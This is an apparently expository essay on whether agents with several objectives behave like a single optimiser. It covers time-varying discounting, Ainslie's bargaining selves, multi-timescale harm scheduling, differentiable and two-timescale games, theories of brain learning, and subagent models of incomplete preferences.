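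The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, play has about 0.3% as much weight as work. The agent never plays again, although play is as pleasant as ever and the agent would choose to play if it started afresh. Pitis argues against holding an agent, or a society, to its earliest preferences, because preferences change.

Millner and Heal defend the rule with a story about twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner divides an inheritance equally between them. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, so she takes some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed what she spent. They find time invariance more plausible as a description of successive generations, where each generation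 makes its own decisions about things like how much oil to extract. A mind resembles both cases. Work and play persist like the twins, so yesterday's play can count against today's. But the agent that decides today, like a new generation, may not feel bound by yesterday's plan.

They cite some empirical support for their account. Adams and colleagues studied household spending and rejected a model with constant weights and a common discount factor, but found considerable support for one whose weights shift in this way.

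Pitis proposes two compromises. In the first, the agent commits itself for *N* steps and then resets its weights. By the first day's weights, playing once and working for the next 30 days is worth about 3.09 even if nothing afterwards has any value, compared with 3.00 for always working. The agent therefore loses little, by those weights, if they later stop controlling its choices. But it breaks its original plan at every reset, so the procrastinator plays once every *N* days.

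The second compromise, historical discounting, phases out old preferences gradually. At each step the new weight is

η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × original weight,

where γᵢ is the objective's discount factor, γ is that of the whole, and η is a number from 0 to 1. When η is 0, the agent starts afresh every day and procrastinates. When it is 1, the first day rules for ever.

In the example, play yields 0.5 and work yields 0.3, so the agent plays whenever the ratio of play's weight to work's weight is above 0.6. If γ is 0.9 and η is 0.95, this ratio falls from 1 to 0.58 after one day and eventually settles near 0.11, so the agent plays once and then works. If η is 0.5 instead, the ratio settles near 0.69, so the agent never starts work.

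Pitis also works out what happens if the agent's taste for daily play changes, over the first ten days, into a taste for occasional play:

| η | Resulting plan | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
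| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

A high η satisfies the first day's preferences almost fully and still lets the new preference take over eventually. But the agent departs slightly from dynamic consistency at every step, and the change takes a long time. With η at 0.98, the agent works for 50 days before it acts on a preference that was fully formed by day 10.

### Bargaining with later selves

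The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a different explanation of how people keep their plans, which needs no change in weights. His approach, which he calls picoeconomics, treats a person as a succession of selves who bargain with one another. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, starts from the curve

present value = immediate value / (1 + k × delay),

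where *k* measures impatience. Two such curves can cross. A person may prefer the larger, later reward while both are distant and switch to the smaller one as it comes close.

Ainslie reviews evidence that such preference reversals occur in pigeons as well as people. Pigeons will also peck a key that only prevents a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Reversals can occur even when the smaller reward is delayed. Some people prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three, but not $50 in four years to $100 in six. This is evidence against the view that reversals happen only when an immediate reward arouses an appetite.

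The procrastinator's days fit Ainslie's account of the bargaining well. Each day's self gains 0.2 by playing, whatever the later selves do, but it values all of them working at 3.00 and all of them playing at only 1.00. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which every player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) describes a line of research on equilibria in such games between a person's successive selves, going back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s.

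Now suppose the agent expects a single day of play to end its working habit for good. Playing today is then worth 1.00 in total and working today is worth 3.00, so the agent works. The expectation is self-fulfilling, because a self who expects all the later selves to play has no reason to work. In Ainslie's version, no self retaliates against another. A recovering alcoholic avoids one drink because taking it would destroy her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason to refuse the next.

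Such a rule is vulnerable to exceptions. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so each day's self would like an exemption for that day alone. In Ainslie's example, an alcoholic may allow herself to drink on New Year's Eve, then on her birthday, then on Saturdays. He thinks a rule survives best when there is a clear line between keeping and breaking it, such as the line between no alcohol and some. A dieter has no such line, because she has to eat something. Ainslie cites figures showing that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight in the long term. The comparison is suggestive at best, because smoking, drinking and overeating differ in many other ways.

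His evidence on bundled choices is more direct. Suppose *k* is 1 and a person chooses between 4 units now and 10 units in two days. The delayed reward is worth about 3.3 now, so she takes the 4. Now suppose one decision settles four such choices, ten days apart. The four smaller rewards are worth about 4.68 in total and the four larger ones about 4.84, so she waits. A single exponential discounter would choose the same way in both cases, because both rewards in each later pair shrink by the same proportion.

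In an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello that Ainslie describes, students chose larger, later rewards more often when they made five choices at once than when they made them one at a time, whether the rewards were money or slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found the same effect in rats choosing amounts of sugar water for three trials at once, so the effect of bundling choices does not depend on language or culture. The rat results don't show whether people see each choice as a precedent for later ones, as the bargaining account requires.

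### One discounter or many

Ainslie's selves follow one another in time and all have the same discount curve. He presents his theory as an alternative to models in which different brain centres have incompatible goals. His account therefore supports the idea of conflict within a person, but not the idea of subsystems that exist side by side.

A single hyperbolic discounter would make the same choices as several subsystems, so present bias alone does not show that a mind has more than one. When discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum of the discounters has the same value function as the single hyperbolic discounter, and the two therefore choose alike in every situation, including preference reversals. The procrastinator could also be a single planner, since one that discounted fun at 0.5 and achievement at 0.9 would put off work for ever too. Jackson and Yariv point out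 the converse danger, that economists who fit one representative consumer to a population may find present bias that no member has.

The shape of the curve can rule out particular mixtures. Some economists and neuroscientists have proposed a sum of two exponentials, one steep and one shallow, partly because brain scans seemed to show some regions responding only to imminent rewards. Such a sum resembles a hyperbola at first, but after 50 steps the mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 gives a reward about 0.3% of its immediate value, while the curve 1/(1 + t) gives it about 2%. Ainslie argues that bundling is effective because of the hyperbola's higher tail. He accepts that a mixture can produce bundling if it already contains a patient component, but objects that this assumes the patience a theory of self-control should explain. Even if two exponentials fitted the curve perfectly, a single planner could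 be discounting that way.

A computer program can have many time horizons and only one objective. William Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), trained a learner to estimate the value of the same rewards under many exponential discount factors and combined the estimates into an approximately hyperbolic value. None of the estimates controls the agent separately. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a method that keeps plans consistent over time outperforms this hyperbolic method, which gives designers a reason to avoid preference reversals, whether they come from one discounter or several.

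Uncertainty can also change the shape of the discount curve. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains that a discount factor can stand for the probability that a task continues for another step. If an animal doesn't know whether its chance of surviving each day is 0.5 or 0.9, and thinks both equally likely, it should weight a reward in *t* days by the average of 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ. This produces the same falling discount rate as before, even though the animal has only one objective. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* credits Peter Sozou with the idea that uncertainty about such risks can produce hyperbolic discounting.

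However, an animal uncertain about its chances of survival need not procrastinate. Surviving a day is evidence that those chances are good. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of survival under it, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 0.5:0.9. Pitis's rule gives the procrastinator the same weights after one day. An animal that learns from its own survival therefore keeps to its plans, while one that returns to even odds every morning reverses them. An observer could tell the two animals apart by their repeated choices, but each has only one objective.

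### Harm by the day, the month and the year

Objectives can also differ in timescale when the agent does not discount. Mertens and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their simulated workplace, so a dose of poison counts equally whenever it comes. The objectives differ in the period over which doses add up to harm. A large dose can injure someone within a day, moderate doses over a month, and small ones over many months or years. Of the criteria already described, RSR applies to daily harm, ESR to monthly harm and SER to the long-run average.

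A worker's average daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, with some random variation. The worst task has a toxicity of 70. The most skilled worker, with a skill of 0.75, receives about 17.5 a day from it. This is below the daily threshold of 25, but over 30 days it adds up to 525, well above the monthly threshold of 400. Someone else therefore has to take a turn, but the least skilled worker, with a skill of 0.2, would receive about 56 in a day, which exceeds the daily threshold and could injure them immediately.

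Mertens and colleagues then optimised all three timescales together. They multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities, so a schedule that scored very low on any one would score badly overall. They searched for a good policy with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations and favours the better ones. The resulting policy moved workers around but usually gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task, even more often than the policy trained on SER alone.

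The way the scores were combined probably explains much of this. Each of the three utilities adds up a score between 0 and 1 for every worker. Multiplying the three utilities prevents the policy from neglecting a timescale, but not from neglecting a worker. A schedule that protects two workers completely and the third not at all gets two-thirds of the maximum on each timescale and about 30% overall. A schedule that keeps all three workers exactly at the thresholds gets half on each timescale and only 12.5% overall.

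Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice as a sign that no schedule can keep everyone safe, and conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. Someone who looked only at daily or monthly harm might miss this. They may be right, but such a small heuristic search can't establish that no safer schedule exists. To protect every worker, a designer could also multiply the workers' scores together, or maximise the lowest score.

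## Subsystems that each minimise their own loss

In Mertens and colleagues' workplace example, one algorithm combined all the scores before it chose a schedule. A mind might have nothing that combines its objectives, with each subsystem instead adjusting its own variables to lower its own loss. Whether the subsystems together then behave like a single loss-minimiser depends on how they affect one another, and can be tested exactly.

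The test comes from the study of differentiable games. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines such a game as a set of players, each of which controls some variables and has a smooth loss that may depend on all the players' variables. The players can be very simple. The paper mainly concerns neural networks that learn by cooperating or competing with one another.

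### The condition for a single loss

Suppose one part controls *x* and has the loss ℓ₁, while another controls *y* and has the loss ℓ₂. Each part follows the gradient of its own loss, which means that it moves its variable downhill at a speed equal to the slope and treats the other variable as fixed:

dx/dt = −∂ℓ₁/∂x and dy/dt = −∂ℓ₂/∂y.

The pair acts as one minimiser if some single loss L has these same slopes. For any smooth function of two variables, the rate at which its *x*-slope changes with *y* equals the rate at which its *y*-slope changes with *x*. So L can exist only if

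∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y = ∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y

for all values of *x* and *y*. A small change in *y* must alter the slope that moves *x* by exactly as much as the same change in *x* alters the slope that moves *y*. The condition is also sufficient. When it holds, anyone can construct L by starting at one point and adding up the slopes along a path, because every path to the same destination gives the same total.

With more variables, the rates of change form a square matrix. Each row stands for a variable whose slope changes, and each column for a variable that causes the change. A single loss exists if and only if the matrix is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game.

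Parts with conflicting objectives can still descend a single loss. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, one part adjusts *x* to reduce ℓ₁ = x² + y² and the other adjusts *y* to reduce ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²), so whatever one part gains the other loses. But neither variable affects the slope that moves the other, so both cross-derivatives are zero. The parts are therefore uncoupled, and their joint motion is descent on x² − y². Coupled parts can also share a single loss, provided that each influences the other equally.

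### A pair that circles for ever

Now let *x* minimise xy while *y* minimises −xy. The cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so no single loss has both slopes. The motion is

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

If the pair starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, *y* rises at first. Once *y* is positive, *x* falls, eventually passing zero. A negative *x* then makes *y* fall, and the pair eventually returns to its starting point. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that the pair circles the origin, the only point at which neither part can lower its loss by moving alone.

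The loss of *x* rises and falls twice on each lap, between 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss of *y* does the opposite. No function of *x* and *y* could keep falling throughout a lap, because both variables return to their old values at the end of it, and so does every function of them. If each part instead changes its variable in separate steps of a tenth of the slope, the pair spirals outwards, and after 100 steps it is about 1.6 times as far from the origin as at the start.

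In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and each minimises its own loss. Letcher and colleagues note that neither loss is a useful guide to image quality, and that without a single objective there is no general way to measure progress.

### Separating descent from rotation

Balduzzi and colleagues write the matrix of any game as the sum of a symmetric matrix, S, and an antisymmetric matrix, A. S averages each pair of mirror-image entries, and A contains half their difference. If A is zero, the game is a potential game and the parts descend a single loss. If S is zero, Balduzzi and colleagues call it a Hamiltonian game, after the physics of systems with constant energy. In such a game, half the sum of the squared slopes never changes. For the circling pair this constant is ½(x² + y²), so the pair stays at the same distance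 from the origin.

Most games mix the two. Suppose *x* minimises 0.05x² + xy and *y* minimises 0.05y² − xy. The pair still circles the origin, but its distance from the origin shrinks by nearly half on every lap, so it converges there.

The split divides the matrix at each point, but it may not divide the motion into a potential game plus a Hamiltonian one. With two variables, the motion divides this way only if A is the same everywhere. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) explains that the matrix also depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, measuring *x* in different units from *y* can make a symmetric matrix asymmetric without changing the motion. The paper gives an exact division for games in which each player has finitely many strategies. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) describes how such divisions place finite games on a spectrum from fully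 aligned interests to completely conflicting ones.

A designer who knows A can stop the circling. Balduzzi and colleagues' correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, changes the motion of the original pair to

dx/dt = −y − λx and dy/dt = x − λy,

where λ is a positive constant, so the pair spirals inwards. Letcher and colleagues tested the correction on adversarial networks that had to imitate data with 16 clusters. Ordinary descent failed completely, while the corrected version converged quickly. But the correction uses the cross-derivatives of both losses, so a part that applies it no longer minimises its own loss alone. It has started to take account of the other part.

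### A falling quantity without a gradient

The pair that spirals inwards is not following the gradient of any function, because its cross-derivatives are still unequal (1 and −1). Yet ½(x² + y²) falls at every moment. The rotation moves the pair at right angles to this function's slope, which leaves its value unchanged, while the small descending component lowers it. Engineers call a quantity that always falls in this way a Lyapunov function, and they can use one to show that a system settles even when it is not doing gradient descent.

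Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that such systems can nevertheless be described as a kind of gradient descent. In natural gradient descent, the variables θ move according to

dθ/dt = −M⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and M is a symmetric matrix that sets how to measure distance in each direction. If a continuous motion lowers L at every moment, there is always an M that puts the motion in this form. The motion only has to make an angle of less than 90° with the direction of steepest descent.

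However, M may be very uneven. In the inward spiral, the angle is about 84°, and even the most uniform M that works counts a step in one direction as 20 times as long as an equal step in another. In the circle, the angle is exactly 90°, and no M works. Shoji and colleagues replace the loss with its average over a longer period, which extends the result to rules that sometimes raise the loss but lower it over that period.

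This makes it easy to describe a learning system as minimising something, since M can be worked out afterwards from the motion. It is just as easy to describe the system as many minimisers. In any smooth motion of *x* and *y*, the speed of *x* depends only on *x* while *y* is fixed, and every continuous function of one variable is the slope of another function. So *x* always descends some loss, and so does *y*. Both descriptions therefore have little content without independent evidence about the losses, such as a circuit that computes one of them and sends the result to the part that learns.

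### Fast parts and slow parts

Adjustment speed matters because a fast part can respond before a slow part has moved far. Suppose a fast *y* minimises ½(y − x)², and so follows *x*, while a slow *x* minimises ½x² − 0.75xy. Each minimisation holds the other variable fixed.

Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 2. The loss of *x* is −1 and its slope is 0.5, so *x* moves down. At 1.9 its loss has improved to −1.045, but when *y* follows to 1.9, the loss rises to about −0.90, worse than at the start. The same thing happens at every step until both variables reach zero. When *y* = *x*, the loss of *x* is −0.25*x*², so zero is the worst point *x* could have reached. If the update to *x* had accounted for the response of *y*, it would have used a slope of −0.5*x* instead of 0.25*x*, and *x* would have increased.

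Strangely, this pair does behave like a single minimiser. The cross-derivatives are −0.75 and −1, but multiplying the loss of *y* by 0.75 makes them equal and changes only how fast *y* moves. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced potential games, allowed this kind of rescaling, as Balduzzi and colleagues explain. The single loss is

φ = ½x² − 0.75xy + 0.375y²,

and it falls at any combination of speeds, because each part lowers it whenever that part moves. Its minimum is at x = y = 0.

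But φ is not a weighted sum of the parts' losses, and its minimum at x = y = 0 is not Pareto-optimal, because moving to x = y = 1 lowers *x*'s loss and leaves *y*'s unchanged. A whole that ranked outcomes by φ would therefore violate the strong Pareto condition discussed with Harsanyi's theorem. So a single loss can describe all of a system's motion exactly and still be a poor summary of its parts' losses.

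In other pairs, the relative speeds decide whether the system settles at all. Suppose *y* keeps the same loss, but *x* minimises 2xy − ½x². With these losses fixed, the pair settles at zero if *y* adjusts faster than *x*, moves further and further away if *y* adjusts more slowly, and oscillates for ever if the speeds are equal.

The mathematician Vivek Borkar proved in 1997 that a fast part and a slow part settle together under certain conditions. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the result for parts that update in separate, noisy steps. The main conditions are:

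- Smooth updates: a small change in the variables causes a proportionately small change in the updates.
- Well-behaved noise: the noise averages zero given everything that happened earlier, and its variance grows no faster than the square of the variables.
- Bounded variables: neither part runs off to infinity, which usually needs its own proof.
- Shrinking steps: each part's step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
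- Separate timescales: the slow part's step size becomes negligible compared with the fast part's.
- Unique resting points: for every value of the slow variable, the fast variable has one stable value that depends smoothly on it. If the fast variable stays there, the slow variable also has a single resting point, which it approaches from anywhere.

The pair then converges to this joint resting point with probability 1. For example, at step *n* the fast part could use a step size of 1/n^0.6 and the slow part 1/n. The fast part's step size is about 6 times the slow part's after 100 steps and about 40 times after 10,000. The slow variable hardly moves in the time the fast variable takes to settle, so the fast variable stays close to settled as the slow one changes.

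The theorem does not require the joint motion to be a gradient. It also does not guarantee a good result for either part. The first example settles, as the theorem predicts, but at the worst point for *x*.

Borkar also considers fast parts that never settle. The slow part then responds to a long-run average of the fast part's behaviour. If the fast part is the two variables that circle each other, and the slow part responds to x², then that average depends on the circle's radius. On a circle of radius 1, x² averages 0.5, but on a circle of radius 2 it averages 2. The losses don't determine the radius, so they don't determine what the slow part does. Borkar proves that the slow part's long-run behaviour lies within a certain set of possible motions, but leaves open how to tell which will occur.

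### Learners that already have this form

According to *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), the usual reason for using two timescales is that an algorithm calls a slow, iterative subroutine at every step. Running both at once, with the subroutine on the faster timescale, can give the same result as waiting for the subroutine to finish each time.

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning train two subsystems with separate objectives. The critic estimates the discounted reward that follows from the current behaviour, and its loss is the error in this estimate. The actor changes the behaviour to raise the reward that the critic predicts. This change makes the critic's old estimates wrong, and its new estimates then change which behaviour looks best. *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* lists work by Vijaymohan Konda and Borkar (1999) among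 the convergence proofs for two-timescale methods.

The actor resembles the slow *x* in treating the critic's current estimates as fixed. It usually avoids the same trap because of the policy gradient theorem. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the true slope of the expected reward can be calculated without working out how those estimates will change. But if the lake dries up and the critic is slow to correct its estimate, the actor keeps improving its route there even though the water is gone.

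The critic itself may not follow the gradient of any function. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards a target: the reward received there plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose an animal walks in a loop from the plain to the lake, from the lake to some shade, and from the shade back to the plain. With V for an estimate and r for a reward, the estimate for the plain changes according to

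dV(plain)/dt = r(plain) + γV(lake) − V(plain),

and the other two estimates follow the same pattern. The lake's estimate affects the plain's with strength γ. But the plain's estimate has no direct effect on the lake's, because the animal never walks straight from the lake to the plain. The matrix is therefore not symmetric, and the updates are not the gradient of any function. Etienne Barnard established in 1993 that temporal-difference learning is not true gradient descent. The asymmetry disappears if the animal walks each path equally often in both directions.

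In the loop, every estimate still ends up correct. An error in the lake's estimate passes to the plain's, then to the shade's, then back to the lake's, shrinking as it goes. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) explains why. It considers estimates that are weighted sums of given features of each state, including the case of a separate estimate for every state. The average update has exactly the same component in the direction of the final answer as half the gradient of a certain bowl-shaped function. The rest of the update is at right angles to that direction. If the steps are small enough, the distance to the final answer therefore falls on average, much as it does in the inward spiral.

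The guarantee does not extend to neural network estimates in general, and the method can diverge when it uses them. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, found one way to prevent this. They treat the network as having two roles, supplying the target and learning to match it. If the target were frozen, learning would be ordinary descent towards the best network for that target, but the target moves whenever the network learns.

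Settai and colleagues add random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights, both of which pull the network towards the best match for its current target at a rate that they call ρτ. A constant, Lₚ, measures how sensitive the matching problem is to changes in the target. If ρτ exceeds Lₚ, the gap G between the current network's penalised loss and the lowest possible loss for the current target satisfies

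G(t) ≤ e^(−2(ρτ − Lₚ)t) G(0).

With ρτ at 3 and Lₚ at 1, for example, the gap shrinks by at least 98% in one unit of time. The gap keeps shrinking even though the best match itself moves, and the network approaches a single resting point. This result applies to the average updates of a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The noise and the penalty that make the network stable also shift the resting point away from the true values. When some network of this kind can represent those values exactly, the upper limit on the error is proportional to the square root of 1/(1 − γ), so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises it about threefold if nothing else changes.

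Temporal-difference learning can have an asymmetric matrix even though it has one reward and no conflicting goals, so asymmetry doesn't show that a system has several objectives. Symmetry doesn't rule out several objectives either, as the earlier potential game shows.

### The brain as a set of loss-minimisers

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, propose that the brain consists of many learners that minimise different losses, which they call cost functions. They claim that these cost functions differ between brain areas and change during development. One area might reduce errors of movement, while another reduces errors in predicting what the eyes see. An area may compute its own cost function or receive one from another area. They also claim that learning takes place within specialised structures that evolution has matched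 to particular problems.

Marblestone and colleagues recognise that almost any process can look like optimisation, and mention that physicists describe the laws of motion as minimising a quantity called action. Their hypothesis is more specific, because it claims that the brain has machinery that experimenters could look for. This machinery would work out how each neuron in a many-layered network should change to improve the overall result, and would specify which cost function each network must reduce.

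One argument for diverse cost functions is that it may be easier for evolution to specify a cost function that leads quickly to a solution than to specify the solution itself. Even powerful general learning from the senses might not teach an infant what it needs to know in the right order. A simple innate rule could help; for example, a brain area that learns to recognise faces might start with a rule that detects two dots above a line, then use signals related to social reward to learn about expressions. A duckling memorises its parent's appearance, then uses this memory to set goals as it learns to forage.

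These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that any brain area follows the gradient of a cost function. Some evidence about synapses, the connections between neurons, counts against this idea. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) note that some synapses strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together, while others weaken. The same local signals can therefore cause opposite changes, and no known mechanism coordinates them. Ninou and colleagues show that mixtures of such rules, or of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, generally produce learning that is not gradient descent on any objective.

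To find out whether such a brain could still learn, they studied a network trained to reproduce the output of another network, and reversed the learning rule for some of its neurons. The smallest case has one input weight, w₁, and one output weight, w₂, whose product must equal a target. Every solution is stable under gradient descent, but when the rule for the output weight is reversed, only those in which w₂ is larger than w₁ in absolute value remain stable.

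Larger networks tolerate more reversed rules. Learning can remain stable when up to about half of the rules for the output weights are reversed. If the reversed rules instead affect the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, stable learning requires more than about three hidden neurons per input. Beyond these limits, learning can become chaotic and destroy performance. In some cases, however, the reversed rules made learning faster, because they temporarily raised the loss and moved the network away from places where gradient descent nearly stops.

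Ninou and colleagues used mathematical analysis and simulations to show what mixed learning rules could do, so their results don't establish that the brain works this way. The results remove one objection to Marblestone and colleagues, since a brain could lower its cost functions without following their gradients. But all the neurons in these networks share one error, so diverse learning rules are not evidence for diverse objectives.

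Some engineered controllers have subsystems with different objectives. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) lists "modular objectives" among the principles of hierarchical control. In one design it describes, a low-level controller first learns to reproduce recorded human movements. A high-level controller is then added and learns from a task's reward how to direct those movements. The low-level objective is useful because it provides more frequent and more informative error signals than the task does. If the low-level controller is then fixed, the high-level one has an ordinary learning problem with a single objective. This is the limiting case of separate timescales, in which one part stops learning before the other starts. The simplification doesn't apply to brain areas that keep learning at the same time.

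Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of the brain with a similar division of labour. In his model, the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, acquires almost all of its useful content during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate circuits for needs such as hunger and thirst. It sends the learning subsystem a reward signal and many narrower training signals. Parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict bodily responses, for example whether a thought is likely to be followed by eating, and the steering subsystem uses these predictions to set the reward.

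Byrnes's model has many learners, but most of the learning happens in one of its two subsystems. The other, the steering subsystem, need not minimise a loss at all. Its innate rules change over evolutionary time, so they are nearly fixed during one life, like the slow variable in a two-timescale system. Its signals do change, because they depend on the predictions that it helped to train. The two subsystems therefore influence each other, and nothing in the model guarantees that their joint learning follows a single loss. Byrnes's model is more definite than Marblestone and colleagues' proposal about where the training signals come from, which makes it easier to test against anatomy.

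### One quantity for the whole brain

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the opposite claim. According to his free-energy principle, perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity. Let *o* be what the senses register, *z* its hidden causes, *p* the brain's model of the world and *q* its current beliefs about *z*. The free energy is

F = −log p(o) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | o)).

The first term is surprise, which is high when the sensations are improbable under the model. The second measures how far current beliefs are from those that Bayes's rule would give, and it is never negative. Perception lowers F by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the sensations.

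Needs enter through the model's expectations. A model that expects a well-fed, well-watered body treats thirst as surprising, so drinking lowers F. Suppose the model expects shortfalls of food, *f*, and water, *w*, to be independent and to vary around zero in a bell-shaped curve. The surprise is then a constant plus

f²/(2σ₁²) + w²/(2σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the shortfalls that the model considers normal. This is a weighted sum of two losses. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, it ranks bodily states exactly as Keramati and Gutkin's drive does when *n* is 2 and *m* is 1. So a single free energy can contain as many needs as the model has expectations.

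Marblestone and colleagues, citing work by Friston and Klaas Stephan, say that minimising prediction error explains several properties of the nervous system, but they treat it as one cost function among others. Their point about infants also counts against relying on prediction alone, since a learner could become very good at predicting things that don't matter to it. A supporter of Friston can reply that evolution built the right expectations into the model. The two sides then agree that the brain contains innate, specialised guidance but disagree about whether all of it contributes to one quantity.

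If every part follows the gradient of the same F, any two parts must influence each other equally strongly, after allowing for differences in speed. Each part can also safely treat the rest as fixed, because F falls whichever part moves. A slow part therefore can't be led to its worst point by a fast one, as *x* was. If brain areas have different losses, a slow area can be led there, and the areas can also circle endlessly. An experimenter who knew the losses of two brain areas could hold sensory input steady and check whether one area's response regularly raised the other's loss.

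The result would count against the strong free-energy claim that F is the only loss any part reduces. It would count less against the weaker claim that F falls overall, since F can fall even when there is rotation. It would not settle the matter for Friston, who regards free-energy minimisation as a principle like those of mechanics, which no experiment can falsify, and looks instead for tests of particular models built on it. Almost any stable behaviour can count as minimising free energy if there is enough freedom in choosing the brain's expectations, so the claim yields predictions only after those expectations have been stated.

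## Subsystems with a veto, and incomplete preferences

Subsystems that control separate variables can each act alone, but subsystems that share a single choice, such as which way a body walks, cannot. One way to settle a shared choice is to give every subsystem a veto, so that nothing changes unless they all agree. The whole system may then have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them equally. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom, so no utility function represents them. Researchers disagree about whether the system loses anything by having incomplete preferences, and about whether its preferences would stay incomplete.

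### Refusing to swap in either direction

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. An indifferent agent would trade mushroom for pepperoni plus a penny, then pepperoni for mushroom plus another penny, but this agent would refuse both trades. No utility function over toppings describes it. If one topping had a higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if the utilities were equal, it would accept the pennies.

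Money-pump arguments are a common defense of the axioms of expected utility. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes them as attempts to show that people who violate some requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they faced. The standard example is a cycle of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with A, will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, ending up with A again but three pence poorer. Wentworth's agent can't lose money this way, because it swaps only for things it prefers and its preferences contain no cycle.

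Wentworth then adds plain cheese pizza and a pizza with both toppings. The agent prefers either topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to one. He models the agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Neither objects to adding a topping, but swapping one topping for the other always makes one of them worse off.

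A committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as they contain no cycles. One way is to have a member for every complete ranking that is compatible with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y, so does every member. If it has no preference between them, some members rank X higher and others rank Y higher, so someone vetoes the swap in each direction. Far fewer members are usually enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number that works the order dimension, and in the pizza example it is two.

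The same method covers preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so has no preference between them. His main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is how much wealth each trader has. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios because different traders have grown rich, and the traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth.

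Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour also approximates the choices of a committee, since it depends heavily on the past. If a computer could work out a person's preferences from a complete map of their brain's connections, he would bet that it would find several negotiating optimisers rather than one, though he expects neither picture to be complete.

### A set of utilities

Wentworth left open how to extend his result to uncertainty. For gambles with known probabilities, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, had already supplied the main theorem. They keep the other axioms of expected utility but drop completeness. There is then a set of utility functions such that the agent likes lottery *p* at least as much as lottery *q* if and only if

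E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every *u* in the set,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of *u* under *p*. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose an animal has one utility for food and another for water. It prefers a 60% chance of a meal to a 50% chance, but it does not rank a guaranteed meal against a guaranteed drink, or against a coin toss between the two. Harsanyi's weighted sum ranks all of these, because it gives food and water fixed weights. An agent with a set of utilities prefers one option to another only when every possible choice of weights supports that preference.

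Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, but the number of members can still vary. For example, a new member whose utility is the average of two others' adds no vetoes, because a swap that lowers neither of their utilities can't lower the average.

### The case against vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members have a reason to give up their vetoes. Their example is two people, John and David, who must share a pizza:

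| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
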